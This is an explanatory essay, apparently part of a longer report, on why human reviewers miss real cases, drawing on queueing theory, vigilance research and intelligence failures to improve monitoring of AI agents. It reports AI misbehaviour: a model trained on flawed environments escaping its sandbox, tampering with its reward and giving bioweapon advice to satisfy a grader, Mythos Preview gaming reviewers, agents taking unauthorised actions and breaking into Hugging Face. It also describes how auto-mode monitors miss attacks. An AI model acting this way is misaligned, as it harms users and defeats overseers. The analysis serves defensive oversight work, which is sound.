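NSA analysts had complained for years of having too much material. In 2015 the news site The Intercept published articles from the agency's internal newsletters, which Edward Snowden had leaked. One compared the flow of intercepts to a tsunami, and another warned that analysts could become paralysed by the number of choices they faced. These were individual employees' opinions and do not show how much intelligence went unread. But even a modest excess of work can feel overwhelming, because the backlog keeps growing as long as material arrives faster than analysts can read it.

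If a reviewer can close an average of ten cases per working day and eleven arrive, the backlog grows by one case a day. After a year of 250 working days, 250 cases are waiting, and a new case at the back of the queue will wait 25 working days. Ranking the cases changes which ones wait, but the backlog keeps growing until the reviewer gets fewer cases or closes them faster.

Cases also wait when the reviewer has enough time on average. They arrive in bunches, some take much longer than others, and a reviewer with nothing to do on Monday cannot read Tuesday's cases in advance. In a standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review begins is:

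wait = a / (c × (c − a))

Here a is the number of cases arriving each day and c is the number the reviewer can close in a day. As a approaches c, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait rises steeply. The table shows the result for a reviewer who can close ten cases a day.

| Cases arriving each day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait in working days | Average number waiting |
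|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.4 | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 8 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 | 18 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 | 98 |
| 11 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Increasing the number of cases from 9 to 9.9 a day adds 10 per cent to the work but makes the average wait eleven times as long. Keeping reviewers busy all the time therefore causes long delays, even though it looks efficient.

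Reviewers working near capacity also recover slowly from a surge. If fifty extra cases arrive at once, a reviewer who can handle ten a day and normally gets eight will clear them in about 25 working days. A reviewer with the same capacity who normally gets 9.5 will need about 100. An event like the inauguration could therefore delay routine work for months in an office already close to its limit, although the commission did not establish that this had happened in Washington.

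Giving some cases priority shortens their wait by making the others wait longer. Suppose that, in the same model, nine cases arrive each day, two of them urgent, and the reviewer always starts urgent cases before routine ones. With an eight-hour working day, an urgent case waits a little under an hour and a routine case waits a little over a working day. If two more routine cases arrive each day, urgent cases still wait only about an hour, but the routine backlog grows without limit. A manager who checked only the urgent cases would see nothing wrong, even though the routine backlog would hold every case whose importance somebody had underestimated, as happened with Hasan's.

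### Severity levels and review capacity at AI companies

OpenAI's monitor reviews each internal agent's work within thirty minutes of its completion, then assigns a category and severity level and alerts staff, IT Brief UK reports. The thirty minutes cover only the automated review, not the time until a person makes a decision. In Hasan's case, the first readers were also fairly quick. They took three weeks to read his message, identify him and send the lead, and most of the delay came afterwards.

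The time before an alert matters just as much. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at outside suppliers exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within ninety minutes of learning about it. A company that measured only that response time would count the incident as a success, despite the two weeks of exposure. Companies need to record when a problem began, when it triggered an alert, when somebody first read the alert and when somebody made a decision.

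AiNews reports that OpenAI sent the roughly 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts for human review. Over about five months, that is around 46 a week, close to the fifty or so transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. Companies can choose how suspicious something must look before a person sees it, and they are likely to base that choice partly on how much their staff can read. The similarity between the two figures may still be a coincidence, especially as many of OpenAI's alerts came from deliberate tests.

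Anthropic avoids a backlog by using filters and rankings to bring only about fifty transcripts a week to its researchers. If its agents did twice as much work and produced twice as many flags, the researchers could still read fifty. No backlog would appear, but the share of flags that people read would halve. A company that can review only a fixed number of cases should therefore track how suspicious a case has to be to reach a person, because if that level keeps rising, its reviewers are falling behind.

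Anthropic did develop an ordinary backlog elsewhere, in its review of reinforcement learning environments. These are sets of tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, and a faulty one can teach the model to cheat. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. Automated checks flagged many problems, but staff had to decide on each flagged environment and could not keep up.

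In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It asked each environment's owner to test and fix it, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review before returning to training. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use during the freeze. It still missed some problems, partly because reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms.

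An AI company can pause or slow the work that produces its flags, an option the FBI did not have with Aulaqi's correspondents. This is the surest way to control a backlog, but a company may be reluctant to do it because it also slows the company's own research. Anthropic might find a pause in its agents' daily work harder to accept than a freeze on training environments, since it relies on agents for so much other work.

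### Better ways to run the queue

Reviewers should rank cases by possible harm as well as by how likely the flag is to be correct. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one flagged agent deleted a file its owner can restore, and a 1 per cent chance that another copied passwords and sent them outside the company. If the leak would do a hundred times as much damage, its expected harm is five times as great, so reviewers should examine that case first. It is also more urgent, since a thief could use the passwords until somebody changes them, whereas the deleted file will probably be no harder to restore next week.

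These estimates of harm are rough, and they can reflect what a company already fears. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for cases such as coherent scheming, so the rating depends partly on what the agent was trying to do. That makes sense for finding dangerous models, but an agent that destroys valuable work by mistake also needs a quick response. A company could score damage and apparent intent separately and have a person review any case where either score is high.

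Grouping flags by agent, user or task can cut the number of cases. If 200 flags come from 40 tasks, a reviewer can handle them as 40 cases and see related actions together. San Diego's readers, by contrast, saw Hasan's messages one at a time among thousands of others. The grouping must still work when names or channels change, as the FBI's experience with the website form showed. An agent may start several sub-agents, so each sub-agent should carry an identifier that links it to its parent and to the original request.

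Grouping flags can also hide unusual ones. If 199 of the 200 flags in a group concern the same harmless command, a reviewer may close them all without noticing the one that differs. Software should therefore show the reviewer the most unusual flag in each group, along with a few chosen at random.

Every case that reaches a person should have one named owner, even when the monitor, the agent and the affected system belong to different teams. The owner should be able to get help from the team that ran the agent but should not belong to it. That team knows the work best but also has reasons to think nothing is wrong, much like the Defense Department investigator who assessed an army officer.

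The owner also needs a short deadline, perhaps a day, for reading the case and deciding how urgent it is, and a longer one for finishing it. With only a final deadline, a case can sit unread until the last day, as Hasan's did. Neither deadline gives reviewers more time. If eleven cases arrive each day and the reviewer has time for ten, meeting every deadline means spending about 9 per cent less time on each case. When reviewers keep missing deadlines, managers should reduce the work or add people before they shorten the deadlines.

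A closed case should reopen when relevant evidence appears. Washington promised to reassess Hasan if somebody found more information, but nobody was responsible for looking, and the FBI already had such information. An AI company could automate the search by checking whether new flags share a closed case's agent configuration, task or originating account. Any match would return the case to its former owner, with the old notes attached.

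Reopened cases would soon compete with new ones for reviewers' time. A team that reviews fifty cases a week closes about 2,600 a year. If 2 per cent of those produced a new flag each month, 52 cases a month would reopen, taking up almost a quarter of the team's time. The company would have to reopen only cases where the new evidence added something, and then schedule them alongside the team's other work. MI5's check correctly identified Abedi, but the meeting to discuss him came too late.

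Finally, the company should reserve some reviews for flags that its ranking would leave unread. A team that reviews fifty cases a week could use five of those reviews for flags picked at random from below the cut-off. It would skip only the five least suspicious cases that it would otherwise have read. Over a year, the reviewers would see 260 low-ranked flags. If 2 per cent of such flags were real problems, they would find about five, enough to show that the ranking was missing problems and perhaps what kind. If they found none, the company could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.2 per cent of its low-ranked flags were real problems. Sabotage could easily be rarer than that, so these reviews are better for exposing a faulty ranking than for catching a particular saboteur.

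## How human reviewers miss or dismiss real cases

A reviewer who opens a flagged case promptly can still overlook what is wrong with it, or notice the problem and decide it does not matter. Attention fades during long periods of monitoring. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and they respond less to alarms after hearing many false ones. They also tend to accept an automated system's decision. These effects often occur together but need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it will not help one who expects every flag to be false.

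### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small, regular steps and report the occasional double step. The task was easy, but they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

The European Union allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) suspected that this limit came from laboratory research like Mackworth's, and tested the limit on professional screeners. One group inspected images for an hour without stopping, while another took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Both groups kept up their performance for the full hour, and the breaks made no difference.

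Buser and colleagues also studied screeners at a European airport for four months. The screeners worked in a separate room for up to an hour at a time. The share of threats they found fell over time only when they inspected many images per minute. The researchers concluded that long sessions changed how readily screeners reported a threat, but not how well they could recognise one. They suggested that airports could extend sessions to 30 or 40 minutes.

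Anthropic's researchers read about fifty runs a week, so long monitoring sessions probably cause them to miss few cases. Someone who supervises an agent for hours and approves its actions one at a time is more likely to miss cases for this reason.

### Rare targets

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005 asked untrained people to search simulated luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

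Trained professionals also miss more cases when those cases are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of fourteen radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of images with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing they were in a study. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers, while the original fourteen had missed 30 per cent of the same cancers in normal work.

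That 30 per cent was fifteen cancers. In the later session, each of the six readers found the same seven of them, so those seven were evidently visible to somebody who expected to find cancer. The two settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues thought motivation was an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists should have cared more about patients they believed were real.

People may miss a target because they cannot tell it from harmless material, or because they want more evidence before they report it. Psychologists separate these causes with signal detection theory. If H is the share of targets that people report, and F is the share of harmless cases that they wrongly report, then:

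sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. People with higher sensitivity are better at telling targets from harmless cases, and people with a higher criterion want more evidence before they report one. The radiologists wrongly reported 27 per cent of the healthy cases in the special session and 20 per cent in normal work. Their sensitivity was therefore lower in normal work than in the session (about 1.4 compared with 1.8), and their criterion was higher (about 0.2 compared with −0.3).

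The change in criterion is more typical. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

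Inattention may also play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

Wanting more evidence for a rare event is partly sensible. If only one flag in 1,100 is true, a reviewer should not call every odd transcript sabotage. But people seem to require stronger evidence simply because targets are rare, even when missing one would be very harmful.

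People also miss more targets of a given kind when that kind is rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Professionals might do better, because the players had nothing at stake and little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

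The result is still worrying for a team that reviews several kinds of misconduct together. Its reviewers might often catch agents skipping checks or misreporting their work, and so have no reason to suspect that they had overlooked the one transcript that contained sabotage. The effect could be weaker for transcripts, because reading one is slower and more deliberate than searching an image.

### Frequent false alarms

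Rarity affects how reviewers judge a case, but alert fatigue can stop them from examining it at all. It is familiar in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound many alarms that need no action, and in the security operations centres where companies watch for intruders. Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71 per cent of staff in these centres experience burnout. Burnout is only indirect evidence, though, since an exhausted analyst may still answer every alert.

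Anthropic has published more direct measurements for its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure was 93 per cent.

A high approval rate does not show that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command.

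Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. This fits alert fatigue, although by then they had also been working for longer. Even the early figure is very low, so fatigue that built up during the session cannot explain most of the failure. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that permission requests worked badly, because it was replacing them with an automated check. But real users also try to avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips them, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically.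 Most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a task. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but users may also review them more carefully, because a plan is a single decision about something they care about, while commands arrive by the dozen.

### Deferring to an automated verdict

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite good reason to doubt it, may have contributed to the Claude Code result. Each command the agent proposed was in effect a recommendation, and the tester only had to agree. However, the experiment can't separate deference from habit or inattention, because every tester received the dangerous command as a request from the agent. A cleaner test would show two groups the same commands and tell only one group that an AI model had chosen them.

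Deference to automated monitoring could lead a reviewer to accept a false flag or dismiss a real one. Reviewers who know that nearly all flags are false will give a flag little weight, but they may still trust a summary or severity score produced by another model. If the summary describes an agent's deletion of files as routine cleanup, the reviewer may read the transcript looking for confirmation. A company could guard against this by having reviewers look at the agent's actions and record a first judgement before they see the summary, though this would take longer.

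### The Parkland tip

People also defer to others' earlier decisions. On 14 February 2018 Nikolas Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two warnings about him. *Statement of David Bowdich* (2018), the FBI deputy director's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes how the bureau had handled them.

In September 2017 a man in Mississippi reported that someone using the name Nikolas Cruz had commented "Im going to be a professional school shooter" on his YouTube video. An FBI agent interviewed him and searched FBI databases and public sources. The agent did not think the writer could be identified, and the FBI closed the lead on 11 October. BuzzFeed News' *The FBI Says It Mishandled Multiple Tips About Nikolas Cruz* reports that the bureau had not asked YouTube for help.

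On 5 January 2018 a close friend of the Cruz family called the FBI's national tip line. She said Cruz had bought several weapons, wanted to kill people, was mutilating small animals and had threatened his mother with a rifle. She feared he might shoot up a school. The operator asked none of the standard investigative questions but searched the FBI's records and found the closed lead from Mississippi. After consulting a supervisor, the operator closed the matter without sending it to a field office.

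The earlier lead should have made the call more alarming. The FBI had closed that lead because it could not identify the writer, and the caller, who knew Cruz, described the same threat. Bowdich did not say why the call went no further, so it is unclear whether the staff took the earlier closure as a reason to worry less. He said the FBI "could have and should have done more", but that nobody would ever know whether an investigation would have prevented the attack.

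In 2017 the tip line handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 electronic tips, or about 4,100 a day, with a staff of about 160. If all of them handled tips and worked five days a week without holidays, each would have had about 13 minutes per tip. That is long enough to pass on a warning this specific, so volume alone does not explain the decision not to. In the Parkland case, nobody outside the call centre considered the January warning, whereas at Fort Hood the FBI had sent the lead to another office, where an investigator assessed it.

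As its first remedy, the bureau doubled the number of special agents who supervised the review of tips taken by other staff. More closures should therefore receive a proper check. But the operator had consulted a supervisor about this call, so the extra supervisors might not have changed the outcome.

### The flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

The reviewers of Anthropic's training environments also dismissed some correct warnings. The company had been building tools to catch cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it had detected only late in training. By 2026 it had expanded a handful of detectors into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

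Anthropic caught some problems early. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had not mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments in which the model had learned these habits.

The backlog of flagged environments was one reason for the month-long freeze that April. The other was that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic traced this to faulty settings in code that had become messy, and rebuilt the code during the freeze.

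Some flawed environments stayed in Anthropic's training longer than they should have because reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic did not say how many flags this involved or why it happened. Reviewers are unlikely to have dismissed them because real problems were rare, since more than a tenth of the environments needed repairs. By comparison, fewer than one in 100 screening mammograms shows cancer. Overwork and uncertainty about what counted as a fault are more plausible explanations. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise, which suggests that it also blamed unclear standards and false alarms.

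Anthropic also tested what can happen when flawed environments remain in training, by training a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

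The experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it does not show how much harm dismissing a few flags would do. However, Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to its models' break-ins that summer. Wrongly dismissing a flag on an environment is probably worse than doing so on an ordinary transcript, because training in that environment keeps reinforcing the same behavior.

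### Planting test cases

If reviewers miss targets because they rarely see one, a company could plant test cases so that they see more. Airports already do this with software that adds pictures of fake threats to between 1 and 4 per cent of X-ray images of real bags. When a screener finds one, the software immediately identifies it as a test. Airports mainly use these tests to train screeners and measure their performance, but they may also help screeners find real threats.

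Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with undergraduates who searched for a target letter among similar letters. In one experiment, the target was either a T or an O, and four-fifths of the planted cases contained the same target. Students found that target 70.5 per cent of the time without planted cases and 78.9 per cent with them. Detection of the other target rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. In an earlier experiment, the researchers found little evidence that planted cases helped students find a target that never appeared in those cases.

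Planting sabotage to test reviewers might teach them to look for the kinds that somebody thought to plant. A company should vary its test cases widely and include the rarest and most serious kinds of sabotage, although no set of tests will contain every method an agent could use.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less encouraging results. They compared planted cases with the Australian system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third resolves disagreements. Their participants were young adults, not radiologists, and searched for letters or for blurred discs that stood in for tumours. With planted cases, each image had only one first reader, who used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. Participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that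 they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from images without them. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial.

That seems right for mammography, where a false alarm can lead to further tests on a healthy woman. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases makes more sense when people review agents' transcripts, because another false alarm takes some staff time, while a missed case of sabotage could do serious damage.

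Planted cases also show how often reviewers miss things, if the cases are realistic. Buser cites research in which about a third of the threats planted for airport screeners looked artificial, so screeners might have recognised them as tests. Buser also found that measuring one screener's performance with acceptable reliability takes about 100 planted threats. If 4 per cent of Anthropic's fifty weekly transcripts were tests, there would be about 100 tests a year, enough to assess the team as a whole. If five people shared the work, assessing each of them to the same standard would take about five years.

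### Feedback, second readers and lighter loads

Quickly telling reviewers whether each decision was right can make them miss more real cases. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every case. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, which probably strengthened their expectation that the next case would have no target either. A company could cause the same effect by regularly telling its reviewers that all fifty of last week's flags were false.

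Feedback on planted cases avoids this problem, because every planted case contains a target. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, students who received feedback found 75.1 per cent of targets, compared with 68.0 per cent for those who did not. The evidence for feedback is weaker than that gap suggests, because the improvement from planting cases was not reliably larger with feedback than without it. Explaining planted cases to reviewers who missed them is still a sensible precaution, because those reviewers would otherwise learn nothing from the test.

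A second reader, like a second monitor, helps only by catching cases the first one misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had people search in pairs and found that this did not overcome the tendency to miss rare targets. Becker and colleagues mention another experiment in which searching in pairs did help.

A second reader should help most with lapses of attention, because two people are unlikely to lose concentration at the same moment. Readers who both expect a harmless case could easily make the same mistake, so it may be better to give the second reader a different task, such as assuming that the agent did something wrong and looking for evidence of it. Reading every case twice would halve the number that a team could review, so a company might use second readers only for potentially serious cases and a random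 sample of dismissals.

Companies can also require reviewers to give a reason whenever they dismiss a flag. The evidence for this comes from individual failures, not experiments. In the Parkland case, the first lead was closed because nobody could identify the writer. A note saying so would have shown the operator that this reason no longer applied. A written reason also lets somebody else check the decision and find patterns in wrong dismissals. But busy reviewers may start pasting in the same sentence each time, so the reason should point to something specific in the transcript, such as the instruction that authorised a deletion.

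The evidence for limiting workloads is better. Long sessions lowered the share of threats that Buser's professional screeners found, but only when the pace was high, so the number of cases per hour may matter more than the length of a shift. The Claude Code experiment also supports limiting the number of requests, although the testers would still have approved most dangerous commands if the requests had been cut from fifty to ten. A company would also have to decide what to do with the requests that people no longer saw.

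### AI models as first reviewers

Anthropic's answer was "auto mode", in which an AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they are carried out. It became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check. For other actions, a fast first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully before deciding.

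Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 constructed attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions allowed | Constructed data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

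The second stage cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. It also more than doubled the share of unauthorised actions that got through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

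Having an AI review actions first could also make human review more effective, because a larger share of the cases people see would be dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones, and a company sends every action the AI reviewer blocks to a person. At the error rates above, the person receives about 48 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and never sees the other two. Dangerous actions then make up 17 per cent of the cases instead of 0.1 per cent, and people miss fewer targets when targets are this common.

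In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode did far better than people. It blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those where people approved the actions themselves, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each.

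The testers added almost nothing to the automated check. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 for the check alone. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about sixteen. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people too. A person who gave full attention to a few difficult cases might do much better, but this experiment did not test that.

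AI reviewers can also share blind spots with the agents they check. The early version of auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judged the actions of other Claude models. The same misunderstanding could lead the agent to take a harmful action and the reviewer to approve it. Anthropic's 52 real cases are not a good test for this. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they would not include an action that everybody had overlooked.

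Anthropic took one precaution against the agent persuading its reviewer. The reviewing model receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. In the company's tests, adding this material made the reviewer worse at catching unauthorised actions. Without it, though, the reviewer sometimes cannot tell where the agent got a piece of information, such as the name of a job it is trying to delete.

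Outside attackers can help find blind spots that a company's own tests miss. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting constructed attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improved version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

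When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. A person takes over the approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense if reviewers see few such changes and have time to examine each one. If the requests arrive as often as ordinary permission requests did, reviewers will probably approve most of the dangerous ones.

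## Connecting separate warnings and acting on them in time

A reviewer can judge each case sensibly and still miss a danger that is visible only across several cases. American agencies held several pieces of information about the attackers before the attacks of September 2001 and the attempted airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009, but nobody combined them in time. In 2026 OpenAI missed several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

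### Two hijackers the CIA had already identified

In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had links to al-Qaeda, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and then lost him in Bangkok. It knew he had a US visa. In March a cable reported that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA unit that followed Osama bin Laden opened the cable, but none acted on it. The 9/11 Commission noted that officers in this unit, unlike FBI agents, were not responsible for a case from beginning to end, and the one who had handled the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved on to other work.

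The CIA had another chance to pursue Mihdhar in January 2001, when an informant identified a man in photographs from the meeting who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship USS Cole. This made Mihdhar look more dangerous, but the CIA neither resumed its search for him nor told the FBI agents investigating the bombing about the identification.

That June an FBI analyst showed some of the photographs to those agents in New York. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. Two days later Mihdhar obtained a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

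Another FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, was rereading the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time at a colleague's request. On 21 August she found the Los Angeles cable and saw the connection, and three days later both men were on a watchlist. On 28 August FBI headquarters sent the New York office a lead marked Routine, which gave the office 30 days to respond. The agent assigned to it had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On 11 September he sent a lead to Los Angeles asking for help.

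An experienced agent from the Cole investigation wanted to join the search. The analyst at headquarters told him he could not because of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. He replied that "someday someone will die". The commission found that she had misunderstood the rules and that he could have taken part.

The commission thought the FBI might have found both men if it had used more people and a different approach, since the men were using their real names, but that it would have needed luck as well as skill. The commission rejected the argument that agents who found them could only have followed them onto the planes. The government could have detained them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and that alone might have derailed the plot.

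### The Phoenix memo and Zacarias Moussaoui

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters in a memo that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the bureau list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa information about applicants. The managers named on the memo did not see it until after the September 11 attacks, and the New York office, which also received it, did nothing.

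On 15 August the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The agent on the case suspected a hijacking plot. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his visa, and the FBI wanted to search his laptop. Minneapolis had to show, for the kind of warrant it sought, that he was working for a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. Headquarters thought the evidence was too weak. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up", the Minneapolis supervisor answered that he was trying to stop somebody from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center.

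On 23 August, George Tenet, the CIA's director, heard about Moussaoui's arrest in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. Two days after the attacks, British intelligence reported that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. The commission thought this information would have settled the argument about the warrant if it had arrived in August.

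Nobody connected Moussaoui with the Phoenix memo or with the many reports that summer of a coming attack. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight*, this was partly because the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never worked out what preparations for an attack by aircraft would look like. A suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets would have been an obvious sign, but the center had not asked anybody to watch for it. The attacks also fell between the responsibilities of foreign intelligence agencies, which watched for threats abroad, and domestic agencies, which waited for evidence of a threat from people already in the United States.

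### Flight 253

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate explosives hidden in his clothes as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 approached Detroit. The device caught fire but did not explode.

On 18 November Abdulmutallab's father had told US embassy officers in Nigeria that he feared his son was under the influence of extremists and was going to Yemen. Intelligence agencies had separate reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was working with a Nigerian, and they knew part of his name. The White House (2010) concluded that the government had enough information to identify Abdulmutallab as a likely member of the group and possibly keep him off the plane.

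The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen failures, many of them mundane. The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack, and one of its divisions did not search databases that held relevant material. An FBI analyst could not open some of the reports because her computer profile was misconfigured. An officer misspelled the name of the attacker, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, so the State Department overlooked his valid US visa.

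Poor software made such mistakes more damaging. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center had access to more than 28 separate databases and systems, most with their own login, according to the Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010). To check one name thoroughly, an analyst had to search each system in turn and then compare the results. Analysts also could not search, for example, for everyone with possible links to the group who held a passport or visa that would let them enter the United States.

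Both the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could see all the important reports. The government had intended this overlap so that one organisation might catch what the other missed. But the panel found that people at each stage of the watchlist process assumed somebody else had done the thorough check. The Senate committee found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. The FBI had made much the same mistake a few months earlier with its lead on Nidal Hasan.

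### How far hindsight excuses these failures

In her study of the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the warnings look clear only because everybody now knows what they meant. At the time they were mixed with many irrelevant or misleading reports, which she called noise. In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence is usually ambiguous and every remedy has drawbacks. For example, if analysts raise the alarm more readily, they produce more false alarms, and officials learn to ignore their warnings.

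Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, made a similar point about Flight 253 in his *Statement for the Record* (2010). He told Congress that each day his centre received thousands of pieces of intelligence and added more than 350 people to the watchlist. That is roughly 128,000 people a year. He said the evidence against virtually all of them was much stronger than the evidence against Abdulmutallab had been.

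A fair test of the hindsight defence is whether the agency could have stated a rule in advance that would have caught the case, and how many other cases that rule would have caught. By this test, hindsight hardly excuses the CIA's failure to put Mihdhar on a watchlist. The agency knew his name, his visa and his associates, and could have applied a rule to watchlist such people without knowing about the plot. Once an analyst had understood the files, the government put him on the list within three days.

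The defence is much stronger for the Phoenix memo. Its author was more worried about bombs on planes than about suicide pilots, and the 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on it would have exposed the plot. Moussaoui's case falls in between. The Minneapolis agents suspected a hijacking at the time, without hindsight, but the best evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda arrived too late.

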